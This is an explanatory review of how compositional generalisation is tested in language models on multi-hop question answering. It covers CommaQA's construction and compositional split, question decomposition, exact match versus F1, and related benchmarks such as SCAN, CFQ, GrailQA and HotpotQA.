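# Compositional generalisation of prompted language models on multi-hop question answering, and the role of question decomposition

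## Multi-hop questions, composition and prompting

A multi-hop question takes two or more facts to answer, each of which helps to find the next. Researchers use such questions to test language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A model can have learned every fact a question needs and still fail to combine them, or it can answer correctly without combining them. Much of the research therefore concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It also concerns splitting hard questions into simpler ones, a practical remedy when models lack this ability.

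### The parts of a two-hop question

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate the task by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. The obvious way to answer is to find her birth year, 1984, and then the host of the 1984 Games, the United States. Each lookup is a hop, and 1984 is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next. The question describes this year without stating it.

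A sub-question is a simpler question that covers one hop. The two here are "In what year was Scarlett Johansson born?" and "Which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics?" We need the answer to the first to write the second in full. Let $r_1$ map a person to their birth year and $r_2$ map a year to the country that hosted that year's Summer Olympics. Then $r_1(\text{Johansson}) = 1984$, $r_2(1984) = \text{United States}$, and the answer to the whole question is $r_2(r_1(\text{Johansson}))$. Asking for the capital of the host country would add a third hop and make the United States a second bridge entity.

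Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) already used the term "bridge entity" in *HotpotQA*, a collection of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, and the bridge is Thom Yorke. HotpotQA uses "multi-hop" more loosely than the definition above, because it includes comparisons, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These need two facts but no bridge, since neither lookup depends on the other. One strategy for questions that do form a chain is to break them into consecutive single-hop questions. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) describes a partly automatic way to do this for HotpotQA that produces two sub-questions and their answers for each original question.

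Some multi-hop tests require the model to recall the facts it needs, while others supply them as text, usually among irrelevant material. One HotpotQA setting, for example, gives the model two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

### Familiar parts, new combinations

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, illustrate compositional generalisation with questions about films. A system trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Every name, verb and question pattern is familiar, and only the combinations are new. Keysers and colleagues say that in a good test, the parts should occur about as often in the test questions as in the training questions, so that unfamiliar words cannot cause failures, and the combinations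 should differ as much as possible.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, put the requirement formally. An input $x$ consists of components $c_1, \ldots, c_K$. A function $\phi_k$ turns each component into its own piece of the output, and a function $g$ assembles the pieces:

$$f(x) = g(\phi_1(c_1), \ldots, \phi_K(c_K))$$

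The tester splits the possible inputs into disjoint training and test sets, so that every value of every component occurs in the training set. A model generalises compositionally if it then maps the unseen inputs to the right outputs. The same kind of split works for multi-hop questions, although their functions are nested, with $r_2$ taking as its input the bridge entity that $r_1$ returns.

Much of the current interest in the problem goes back to SCAN, a tiny artificial language that Lake and Baroni (2017) designed to test neural networks in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means a left turn and then a jump; "jump thrice" means three jumps. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.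 When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. None of the test commands had appeared in training, but large parts of them had appeared many times.

In another split, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, in about one in ten training presentations, together with all the simple and composed commands for the other actions, such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set consisted of the composed commands with "jump". Someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" has no trouble with "jump twice", but the best of 180 network configurations scored 1.2%. It had learned what "jump" means and what "twice" does to other verbs, but could not combine the two.

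In a variant of the experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute this to the left-turn action also occurring in the correct outputs for other training commands, such as "walk left", which gave the networks direct evidence of how it is used in context. The jump action occurred only with the bare command. Even the successful networks made errors that are hard to reconcile with having learned the rule. One of them handled "jump right and turn left twice" but missed "jump right and turn left". Adding composed "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy only gradually, to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32.

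SCAN is no longer very difficult for language models. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) obtained near-perfect generalisation from standard networks by making simple changes to the training data, which suggests that the original failure was due in large part to the data and not only to the type of network. Large pretrained models can also do well on SCAN when prompted suitably. Mannekote's (2024) survey, *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models*, reports that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached at least 99% on every SCAN split with just 14 exemplars (worked examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model). Those prompts had the model break each command into simpler ones. The same model reached 16% with a prompt that only showed it how to reason step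 by step.

A tester can make new multi-hop questions by recombining the hops of existing ones. Suppose some exemplars ask which country hosted the Olympics in a person's birth year, and others ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a university's founding year. The test question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year. Both hops, from person to birth year and from year to laureate, occur in the exemplars, but no exemplar joins them.

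### Right answers without the hops

A correct answer to such a question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have taken a shortcut, reaching the right answer without performing all the hops. The Johansson question allows several shortcuts, none of which uses the year 1984. Her name and "United States" occur together in many texts, so a model may produce "United States" merely because her name is in the question. Yang and colleagues call this a subject-object shortcut. In what they call a relation-object shortcut, the model relies on a phrase like "hosted in the country of", after which "United States" is a fair guess whoever the question is about. Johansson was also born in the United States, so a model that gave her birthplace instead would be right by coincidence. Finally, a sentence in the training text may state the combined fact outright, in which case the model needs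 only to have memorised it.

Supplying the facts as text makes memory less important but allows other shortcuts. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, and it gives a former name, so a reader can ignore the reserve. Other questions contain unnecessary conditions. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds two further descriptions of the founder, although the company has only one founder. Min and colleagues conclude that a question's wording cannot by itself make it multi-hop. The evidence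 supplied with the question matters just as much. If a few more paragraphs had described animals with former names, the reader would have needed the reserve to choose between them.

A wrong answer can also have several causes. A model that misses the Johansson question may not know her birth year, may not know where the 1984 Games took place, or may know both and fail to connect them. Asking it the two sub-questions separately helps to tell these cases apart. Xu and colleagues criticise tests of compositional generalisation more broadly for measuring only outputs, which reveal little about the rule, if any, that the model worked out from its examples. The odd "turn left" errors in SCAN support this criticism, because a network that scored 90% had not learned the rule a person would have learned.

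### Prompting instead of training

Lake and Baroni trained their networks only on SCAN. With a large pretrained model, researchers usually leave the weights unchanged and describe the task in a prompt.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) defines zero-shot prompting as giving the model an instruction and no exemplars. In the Johansson example, the prompt is "Answer the question" followed by the question about Johansson and the Olympics, and the correct reply is "United States". Few-shot prompting puts a few solved questions before the new one. Each might ask which country hosted the Olympics in another person's birth year and give only the country, which shows the model what kind of answer to give but not how to reach it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large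 Language Models*, adds the reasoning to each exemplar, so that the model writes in a single response that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games before it gives its answer. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also elicit this reasoning without exemplars (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). Decomposition prompting has a model split the question into sub-questions, which are answered in separate calls. One call returns 1984, and the next asks about the 1984 Olympics without mentioning Johansson. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) use separate prompts for splitting and answering, and a search engine or a small program can take over any step it handles better.

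The usual measure of success is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference. A list must contain every item in the reference and no others.

Prompting also changes what it means for a combination to be new. Lake and Baroni had a complete list of the training commands, so they knew everything their networks had seen. For a prompted model, "seen" can refer to the exemplars, which the experimenter picks and can check, or to the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learned. Outsiders cannot inspect that corpus for most widely used models. An experimenter can choose exemplars that cover every part of a test question but not its particular combination, and still not know whether the combination appeared in the pretraining corpus. Xu and colleagues call this combination leakage and argue that it becomes harder to ignore as the corpora grow.

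The difficulty extends to individual words, because some benchmarks rely on certain words appearing only in a few controlled contexts during training. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, argue that pretraining breaks this control, since the model has already seen the same words in ordinary text. Deleting copies of the test questions from the corpus is not enough either. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found many, and the standard filters missed nearly all of them because those filters match strings of text. A clean result from a string filter is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark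 is uncontaminated. The study's evidence comes mostly from programming problems, so it does not show how common such rewordings are for multi-hop questions.

Brown and colleagues chose the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" to leave open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises something from its training. A benchmark can reduce this uncertainty by using invented names, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. CommaQA, which Khot, Richardson and colleagues (2021) present in *Hey AI, Can You Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents?*, does this for its people and films. It also holds out some questions whose steps occur in training but never in that combination. The invented names do not make the question patterns new, however, since questions about the awards that a film's director has won are common enough outside the benchmark.

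When a prompted model does or does not score lower on CommaQA's new combinations than on its familiar ones, what has the comparison measured? How much of the result depends on the kind of prompt? Does splitting a question into sub-questions still help the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026?

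## How CommaQA and its compositional split are built

To interpret a low score on CommaQA's new combinations, we need to know how the questions were made. *Learning to Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents* (Khot, Richardson and colleagues, October 2021) describes a draft of the benchmark, and *Hey AI, Can You Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents?* (Khot and colleagues, May 2022) describes the final version. The two versions share a design, but some of the statistics and most of the scores differ.

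### Questions for several agents

CommaQA is short for "communicating with agents for QA" (question answering). An agent is any existing software that takes a request in ordinary language and returns an answer. In an example from Khot and colleagues, a person buying a series of books might ask Google Assistant which books belong to the series and then tell Amazon's Alexa to order them, since neither assistant can do both. CommaQA is meant to encourage systems that combine agents in this way, as an alternative to training one very large model to do everything.

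In the intended form of the challenge, a system receives complex questions with their final answers, access to the agents, and examples of questions that each agent accepts. It has to work out how to split the complex questions. No existing method could learn from so little, so Khot and colleagues also gave every model they tested either correct decompositions or the facts that the agents look up.

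CommaQA has four agents. TextQA answers from sentences and TableQA from tables. KBQA uses relations from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday knowledge, and MathQA does arithmetic. All four are simple lookup programs rather than language models. They make no mistakes on questions they recognise, but they recognise only the wordings that Khot and colleagues wrote for them, and this restriction affects the scores on new combinations.

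### From a list of relations to a question

Building CommaQA starts with a schema, a list of the relations that can hold between different kinds of entity. The schema for CommaQA-E, the dataset about films, has nine relations. People have a birth year, a home country and awards, and they can act in, write, produce or direct a film. Films have a release year and awards.

Khot and colleagues then give the entities invented names, generated by a tool based on the language model GPT-2. A program randomly assigns relations between the entities, which produces a small invented world of facts. Five questions share each world, so 10,000 questions need about 2,000 worlds.

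Memorising the facts of one world does not help with the next. For example, the film Tayenne appears in two of the sample worlds in Khot and colleagues' *Decomposed Prompting*. In one, Lougerière directed it and it won the Cockspit award. In the other, Zayage directed it and it won the Goosehead.

The program next divides the facts among the agents by relation. In E, the facts about who directed what might go to TextQA in one world and to TableQA in another. TextQA's version reads like "Tayenne was a movie directed by Zayage", and TableQA's like "movie: Tayenne; director: Zayage". The question does not indicate which agent holds the facts, so a system may have to query both. Each relation has several accepted question wordings in both directions, such as "Who all produced the movie __?" and "For which movies was __ the producer?"

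The last component is the theory, Khot and colleagues' term for a question template paired with the sequence of agent calls that answers it. One template is "What movies have people born in __ acted in?" The program fills the blank with an entity from the world and runs the calls to get the answer. It drops questions that have no answer or whose answer lists five or more items, and it samples each theory equally often.

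Because a program generates everything, each question comes with a decomposition and a record of the facts used, both known to be correct. Khot and colleagues call these "gold" annotations. But the language is monotonous, because all the wordings come from a fixed list of handwritten patterns.

### One question, step by step

One of the sample worlds in *Decomposed Prompting* has three people and four films. It is much smaller than a standard CommaQA world, which makes it easy to follow. Sclerocybin and Zayage were born in 1935 and Mimicocycle in 1930. The writers and awards of the films are:

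| Film | Writers | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Noenometer | Sclerocybin | Brownbeard |
| Tayenne | Sclerocybin, Zayage | Goosehead |
| Pneumodendron | Zayage, Mimicocycle | Handt |
| Nohit | Mimicocycle | Handt |

The question is "What awards have movies written by people born in 1935 won?"

Answering it takes more than a list of sub-questions, because an agent can handle only one person or film at a time and the intermediate answers are lists. CommaQA therefore has operators that turn an earlier answer into new calls. Let $f$ be an agent, $a$ an earlier answer and $q(\cdot)$ a question with a blank. The three basic operators are

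$$\text{select}(f, a, q) = f(q(a))$$

$$\text{project}(f, a, q) = [(x, f(q(x))) \text{ for } x \in a]$$

$$\text{filter}(f, a, q) = [x \text{ for } x \in a \text{ if } f(q(x))]$$

Select submits one question and returns the answer. Project submits the same question about every item in a list and records which answer belongs to which item. Filter submits a yes-or-no question about every item and keeps the items answered yes.

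1. Select asks "Who were born in the year 1935?" and gets Sclerocybin and Zayage.
2. Project asks "What movies has __ written?" about each of them. The answer for Sclerocybin is Noenometer and Tayenne, and for Zayage it is Tayenne and Pneumodendron. The next step needs a single list without repeats, so two further operations merge the lists and remove the second Tayenne. Three films remain.
3. Project asks "Which awards were given to __?" about each film. After the same tidying, the final answer is Brownbeard, Goosehead and Handt.

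The bridge entities here are therefore lists, first of two people and then of three films. An error in either list can carry through to the final answer.

None of E's question patterns needs filter, but this question would if it asked which of the three films came out after 2000. Filter would apply the question "Was __ released after 2000?" to each film, drop Noenometer (1991), and keep Tayenne (2013) and Pneumodendron (2005). In the numeric set, filter is a natural way to find everyone who threw a javelin further than some distance.

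Other versions of project and filter work on the keys or values of a recorded pairing. Khot and colleagues merged the operators with tidying operations into about 30 combinations, because longer sequences of operations leave more room for error. In their notation, steps 2 and 3 are each a single "project_values_flat_unique".

The example also contains a shortcut. Its answer includes every film award in the world, so a model could ignore the birth years and the writers, list all the film awards and be right. Khot and colleagues point out that if a world has only two entities of the type a question asks for, the task becomes a multiple choice between three possible non-empty answers. To avoid such shortcuts, they gave E worlds many irrelevant facts. The average world has 169 facts, of which a question needs between seven and eight.

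### The three sets

CommaQA has three sets, which differ in how clearly the questions describe the steps needed to answer them. The numbers of theories and steps in the table come from the published version. The other figures come from the draft, in which the I set had five theories.

| | CommaQA-E (explicit) | CommaQA-I (implicit) | CommaQA-N (numeric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Films | Objects people used or helped make | Sport |
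| Agents | TextQA, TableQA | TextQA, KBQA | TextQA, TableQA, MathQA |
| Questions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Theories | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steps per question | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Items per answer | 3.21 | 3.29 | 1.36 |
| Facts per world | 169.4 | 175.7 | 80 |
| Facts needed per question | 7.5 | 6.9 | 15.4 |

In each set, 80% of the questions are for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

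An E question describes all its steps, though usually not in the order a system has to take them. An I question leaves its steps unstated and has one of two forms, "What objects has __ likely used?" or "What objects has __ helped make?" The right steps depend on which facts the world contains. For a person named Loisy, the world contains a field of study, so the chain goes from that field to the jobs of people who study it and then to the objects used in those jobs. For Minimiseries, the world contains a job instead, so the chain goes from the job to the field that such workers graduated in and then to the objects used in that field. Only one strategy works for any given person, and the question's wording doesn't show which. Khot and colleagues modelled I questions on StrategyQA, an earlier benchmark with questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, but avoided yes-or-no questions because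 guessing does too well on them.

N questions have more steps, but the steps are easier. In one, the answer is the difference between the best javelin throws from two invented countries, Tranzoid and Coathanger. The solution finds Tranzoid's three throwers, collects their throws (88.0, 79.6, 68.8 and 69.4) and takes the maximum. It does the same for Coathanger's only thrower, whose best is 92.2, and subtracts to get 4.2. The seven steps form two branches that meet at the end, whereas an E question is a single chain.

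### Making the combinations new

The ordinary test split uses the same theories as the training questions, with different worlds and names. For CommaQA-E and CommaQA-N, Khot and colleagues also made a compositional split from new combinations of familiar steps. CommaQA-I has no such split, and one would be hard to interpret because the wording of its questions does not indicate which steps to combine.

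One example of a new question is "What awards have the directors of the __ winning movies received?" It can be compared with the six familiar E patterns in the *Decomposed Prompting* prompts. Two of these have two hops and four have three, which matches the draft's description of E's six theories and gives the average of 2.7 steps.

| Question pattern | First lookup | Second lookup | Third lookup |
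|---|---|---|---|
| Awards of movies produced by people born in a given year | year → people | people → movies produced | movies → awards |
| Awards of movies written by people born in a given year | year → people | people → movies written | movies → awards |
| Movies that people from a given country acted in | country → people | people → movies acted in | |
| Movies that directors from a given country directed | country → people | people → movies directed | |
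| Awards of movies directed by winners of a given award | award → people | people → movies directed | movies → awards |
| Awards of actors in movies that won a given award | award → movies | movies → actors | people → awards |
| **New:** awards of directors of movies that won a given award | award → movies | movies → directors | people → awards |

The familiar patterns use eight of the nine relations, all except release year, and contain ten adjacent pairs of lookups. Looking up people by birth year leads to the films they produced or wrote, and looking them up by country leads to the films they acted in or directed. The winners of a personal award lead to the films they directed, and the films that won an award lead to their actors. Films that people produced, wrote or directed lead to the films' awards, and actors lead to their own awards.

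The new question takes the last familiar pattern and replaces actors with directors. This creates two unfamiliar pairs, from award-winning films to their directors and from directors to their own awards. Two of the three lookups stay the same and keep their positions, but the middle one reverses a familiar relation. The complex questions in the six patterns use the directing relation only to go from a person to that person's films, while the new question uses it to go from a film to its director.

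In another sample world, the films Zalate and Skirtsicine won the Hallowcock award. Their directors, Monsterscar and Teeplemole, won the Glodome and the Goatfly, so the answer to the new question is Glodome and Goatfly. A model that followed the familiar pattern would look up the actors instead. The actors, Teeplemole and Muntaril, both won the Goatfly, so the model would leave out the Glodome and be marked wrong.

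The test does not always detect this mistake. In the sample world with the Erowid award, the directors and the actors of the winning films have won the same awards, the Aniconder and the Trifogation, so a model that read "directors" as "actors" would still score full marks. Such coincidences should be rarer in the standard worlds, which are larger than these tiny worlds made for exemplars.

### How fine-tuned models did

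Khot and colleagues tested pretrained models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on CommaQA. The models are now long out of date, but their results help explain what the compositional split measures.

One kind of model split the questions, using an approach from *Text Modular Networks*. In that paper, Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) trained a "next-question generator" to write one sub-question at a time in a form that an existing model could answer. They used it on HotpotQA and on DROP, a benchmark that includes questions requiring arithmetic. For CommaQA, the generator was T5-Large, a version of Google's T5 language model, trained on the gold decompositions.

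*CommaQA Dataset* (Khot, Richardson and colleagues, 2021), the documentation for the data, gives an example of what the generator was trained on. The input is a question about the awards won by actors in Hallowcock-winning movies, followed by the first step, in which TableQA has named the film Clenestration. The target output is the second step, which sends TextQA the question "Who all acted in the movie #1?" with the operation `project`. The "#1" stands for the answer to the first step. At test time, the generator writes a step, the agent answers it, and the generator writes the next step given that answer.

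A sensible step sometimes fails because the chosen agent lacks the fact or the strategy does not fit the person. A version with search therefore tries several candidate questions at each step. In the draft, search raised exact match from 76.5 to 96.1 on E and from 44.1 to 99.4 on I, but made little difference on N (98.3 against 100). This fits the design of the sets, since E and I are the ones where several decompositions look equally good from the question alone.

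The other models were versions of T5 that read the world's facts as text and wrote the answer directly, without calling an agent. Given all the facts, T5-Large scored only 0.8 on E in the draft, and the much larger T5-11B scored 0.0. The input ran to more than 2,000 tokens (words and word pieces), and Khot and colleagues had to cut it short for T5-11B, which may have contributed to its low score. When they gave the models a shorter list of facts, chosen by a separate classifier trained on the gold annotations, T5-11B reached 43.8 on E.

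The table compares exact-match scores on the two splits.

| Model | E, test | E, compositional | N, test | N, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version: decomposition with search | 100 | 79.4 | 100 | 97.6 |
| Published version: T5-3B | 42.3 | 39.2 | 43.4 | 23.8 |
| Draft: decomposition with search | 96.1 | 69.0 | 100 | 65.0 |
| Draft: T5-Large with selected facts | 38.8 | 15.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |

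The generalisation gap is the score on the test split minus the score on the compositional split. For the decomposition model in the published version, it is 20.6 points on E and 2.4 on N. In the draft, Khot and colleagues examined the model's errors and found that it had understood the new questions correctly, which suggests that the gap on E did not come from trouble combining familiar steps about films.

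Its mistake was in the wording of a sub-question. In training, the model had learned to generate "Who are the actors in the movie __?" For the new question, it generated "Who are the directors in the movie __?" This was a reasonable adaptation that most people would understand, but the lookup programs could not answer it because the wording was not on their list. Khot and colleagues quote two accepted questions about directing, "Which movies has __ directed?" and "What movies has __ been the director of?", which both go from the person to the films. They say they wrote questions for every relation in both directions, so an accepted wording for going from a film to its director should also have existed, and the model failed to produce it.

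So the decomposition model's gap on E comes largely from failing to match an agent's exact vocabulary. The model had put the right steps in the right order, which is most of what we want from compositional generalisation. Khot and colleagues suggest restricting the generator to questions that the agents accept, or detecting the ones they do not. *Decomposed Prompting*, a later paper from the same group, uses another remedy, replacing the lookup programs with a language model that can cope with unexpected wording.

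The gap can also mislead when a model scores low on familiar questions. T5-3B's gap on E is only 3.1 points, much smaller than the decomposition model's, but it answered fewer than half the familiar questions correctly, so its score had less room to fall. The decomposition model still scored twice as high as T5-3B on the new combinations. On N, T5-3B lost 19.6 points, nearly half its score.

The size of the gap also depends on the version of the benchmark. With the same method, the gap on N was 35 points in the draft and 2.4 in the published version. The gap is therefore not a fixed property of the method, and gaps from the two versions should not be compared with each other.

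These results show that the questions can be solved in the intended way, and that a model can still fail by asking poor questions of agents that never make a mistake. They do not show that splitting questions is better than reading the facts and answering directly. The decomposition model had learned from correct splits and could rely on these agents, while the T5 models had to find the facts, combine them and write out the answer themselves.

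### Exact match and long answers

The T5 scores also look worse than they might because exact match gives no credit for an incomplete list. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot and colleagues give the example of a question about awards won by movies whose writers were born in 1933. The correct answer is Hydrallium and Pompasole, but a language model missed one film in an intermediate step and answered only Pompasole.

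An alternative measure, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, the share of the given items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct items that were given:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, so F1 is about 0.67.

The difference grows with the length of the list. Suppose a model finds each correct item with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never adds a wrong one. It gets a list of $n$ items exactly right with probability $p^n$. E answers have 3.21 items on average, so a model that finds 90% of the items would have an exact-match score of about

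$$0.9^{3.21} \approx 0.71$$

or 71%. The lists vary in length, but since none has more than four items, the mixture of lengths changes this result by no more than about one percentage point.

The two measures can differ widely. In the published version, T5-Large with help from gold facts had an exact-match score of 42.2 on E but an F1 of 75.5. The simple calculation above overestimates this F1. A model that fitted its assumptions and had the same exact-match score would find about 76% of the items and have an F1 of about 84. Real models can also list wrong items, and their errors are not independent. For example, a model that misses one person early may lose several films and awards as a result. Still, most of what T5-Large listed was right, although its exact-match score alone would suggest that it usually had little idea of the answer.

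Some of T5-11B's errors may have come from missing facts rather than faulty reasoning. The classifier that chose the facts in the draft kept about 90% of those needed, and an E question needs 7.5 on average. If the losses were independent, only about $0.9^{7.5}$, or 45%, of the questions would keep all the necessary facts. That is close to T5-11B's score of 43.8, so missing facts could account for a large part of the failures on E. For N, the same calculation predicts 20%, well below T5-11B's score of 57.9. One likely reason is that many N facts are dispensable. For example, a model can find a javelin thrower's longest throw without the facts about the shorter ones.

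In the draft, the decomposition model with search had identical exact-match and F1 scores on each split, because the agents returned complete lists and a chain of questions therefore produced either the whole answer or none of it. For models that write the list themselves, the choice of measure can change the apparent size of the generalisation gap. Between the draft's two E splits, T5-Large with selected facts fell by 23.8 points of exact match, from 38.8 to 15.0, but by only 10.8 points of F1, from 72.6 to 61.8. Without the selected facts, its exact match fell from 0.8 to 0.0, while its F1 rose from 30.0 to 30.6.

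## How other benchmarks separate memorisation from composition

CommaQA holds back some question patterns in its compositional split and uses invented names that make remembered facts useless, which guards against models scoring well without composing. Other benchmarks concentrate on familiar question patterns, remembered facts, or shortcuts in the supplied text, and some measure how new their test combinations are.

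### Repeated question patterns

Splitting a dataset at random can produce a test set with little that is new to the model. Keysers and colleagues showed this using CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 computer-generated questions about films, people and companies. The model has to translate each question into a query that would retrieve the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. When they split CFQ at random, 73% of the query patterns in the test set also occurred in training, and all three networks they trained got more than 97% of the test queries right.

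Two older kinds of split are harder. In a length split, the model trains on short examples and is tested on longer ones. For CFQ, the training queries had at most seven conditions and the test queries had more. A program split, or template split, replaces the names and relations in each query with placeholders, then assigns all questions that share the resulting pattern to the same set, either training or test. CommaQA's compositional split is a program split.

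Both methods change only one visible feature of the data. Two queries can have different overall patterns but share most of their smaller pieces, so Keysers and colleagues devised a way to measure the overlap. They call the basic parts atoms and their combinations compounds. For example, the verb "directed" and the frame "Who [verb] [film]?" are atoms, and "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. In CFQ itself, the atoms are the rules that generated the questions and queries, and the compounds are combinations of those rules. A good split has similar atoms in training and test but very different compounds.

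Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha} q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. A case with only two compounds shows what difference this makes:

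| Training shares | Test shares | $D$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ | $D$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the compound that dominates the test is rare in training but present, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the divergence is only 0.15. Removing that compound from training raises the divergence to 0.87. In the third row, training includes a compound that the test never uses. This does not make the test much harder, and the divergence stays low. Keysers and colleagues chose this asymmetry because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about whether its training and test frequencies match. They want atom frequencies to match, so for atoms they use the symmetric value $\alpha = 0.5$.

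They then built splits with maximum compound divergence, or MCD. Their algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to each in turn, choosing the question that brings the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. The resulting CFQ splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. The length splits of CFQ have compound divergences of 0.06 and 0.18. The pattern splits are below 0.01, so a query pattern can be new even when nearly all the combinations inside it are familiar.

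The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks, in percent:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell as the divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. Length still had some effect of its own, since accuracy on one of the CFQ length splits was lower than its compound divergence would predict. On the simpler SCAN commands, the networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, when asked about the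 spouse of a film producer who "executive produced" some films, the best network ignored the "executive produced" condition.

These networks had no pretraining, so they had learned only from their training sets. *Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) tested pretrained models on GrailQA, a set of 64,331 Freebase questions. Crowd workers reworded the questions, so the language is more varied than CFQ's. GrailQA has three levels of difficulty. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the set of all relations, classes and functions (such as counting) in the training questions, and $S_q$ the set of those that a test question $q$ needs. Both sets exclude the names of particular people and places. The last three columns give F1 scores for answers.

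| Level | Condition | Share of test set | Ranking model | Generating model | Generating model without BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, sampled like the training questions | 25% | 67.0 | 53.9 | 51.6 |
| Compositional | $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, but this query structure is new | 25% | 53.9 | 36.0 | 18.5 |
| Zero-shot | some part of $S_q$ is not in $S_{\text{train}}$ | 50% | 55.7 | 29.3 | 3.1 |

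"Zero-shot" here refers to unfamiliar parts, not to prompting without exemplars. At the compositional level, a model might have trained on questions about who produced a show, where it was staged and how many people a theatre holds. The test question could then ask for theatres that hold at least 10,000 people and have staged a show produced by Bob Boyett.

The ranking model did slightly better with unfamiliar parts than with new combinations of familiar ones, probably because it had little composing to do. A program listed the possible queries around each name in the question, and the model only had to choose one. The generating model wrote the query itself, and replacing BERT, Google's pretrained language model, with older word representations hardly changed its score on familiar kinds of question but halved its score on new combinations. So pretraining helped with composition, or at least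 with questions that look new relative to GrailQA's training set, since the definition of $S_{\text{train}}$ does not include BERT's pretraining text.

### Shortcuts in the supplied text

A question that combines facts in a new way doesn't test composition if the model can answer it without combining them. To find out how often this happens in HotpotQA, Min and colleagues trained a BERT model that read each of the ten supplied paragraphs separately and so could not connect any two of them. It scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system then on the public leaderboard. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on bridge questions when given all ten paragraphs, and still scored 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs.

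Min and colleagues then checked 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. In 35, the distractor paragraphs were too weak, usually because only one entity was of the right type. Another 26 contained redundant conditions, eight were simple questions, and four had faulty answers. The model could often answer with little of the question. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, but only one actress in the paragraphs had held such a position. When Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting at the question word (here "What government position was held"), the model's F1 was still 52.1.

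Harder distractors only partly fixed the problem. The model's F1 dropped to 46.8 when the distractors were the wrong paragraphs it scored highest. Retraining it on distractors chosen the same way brought F1 back up to 60.1, even though it still read one paragraph at a time.

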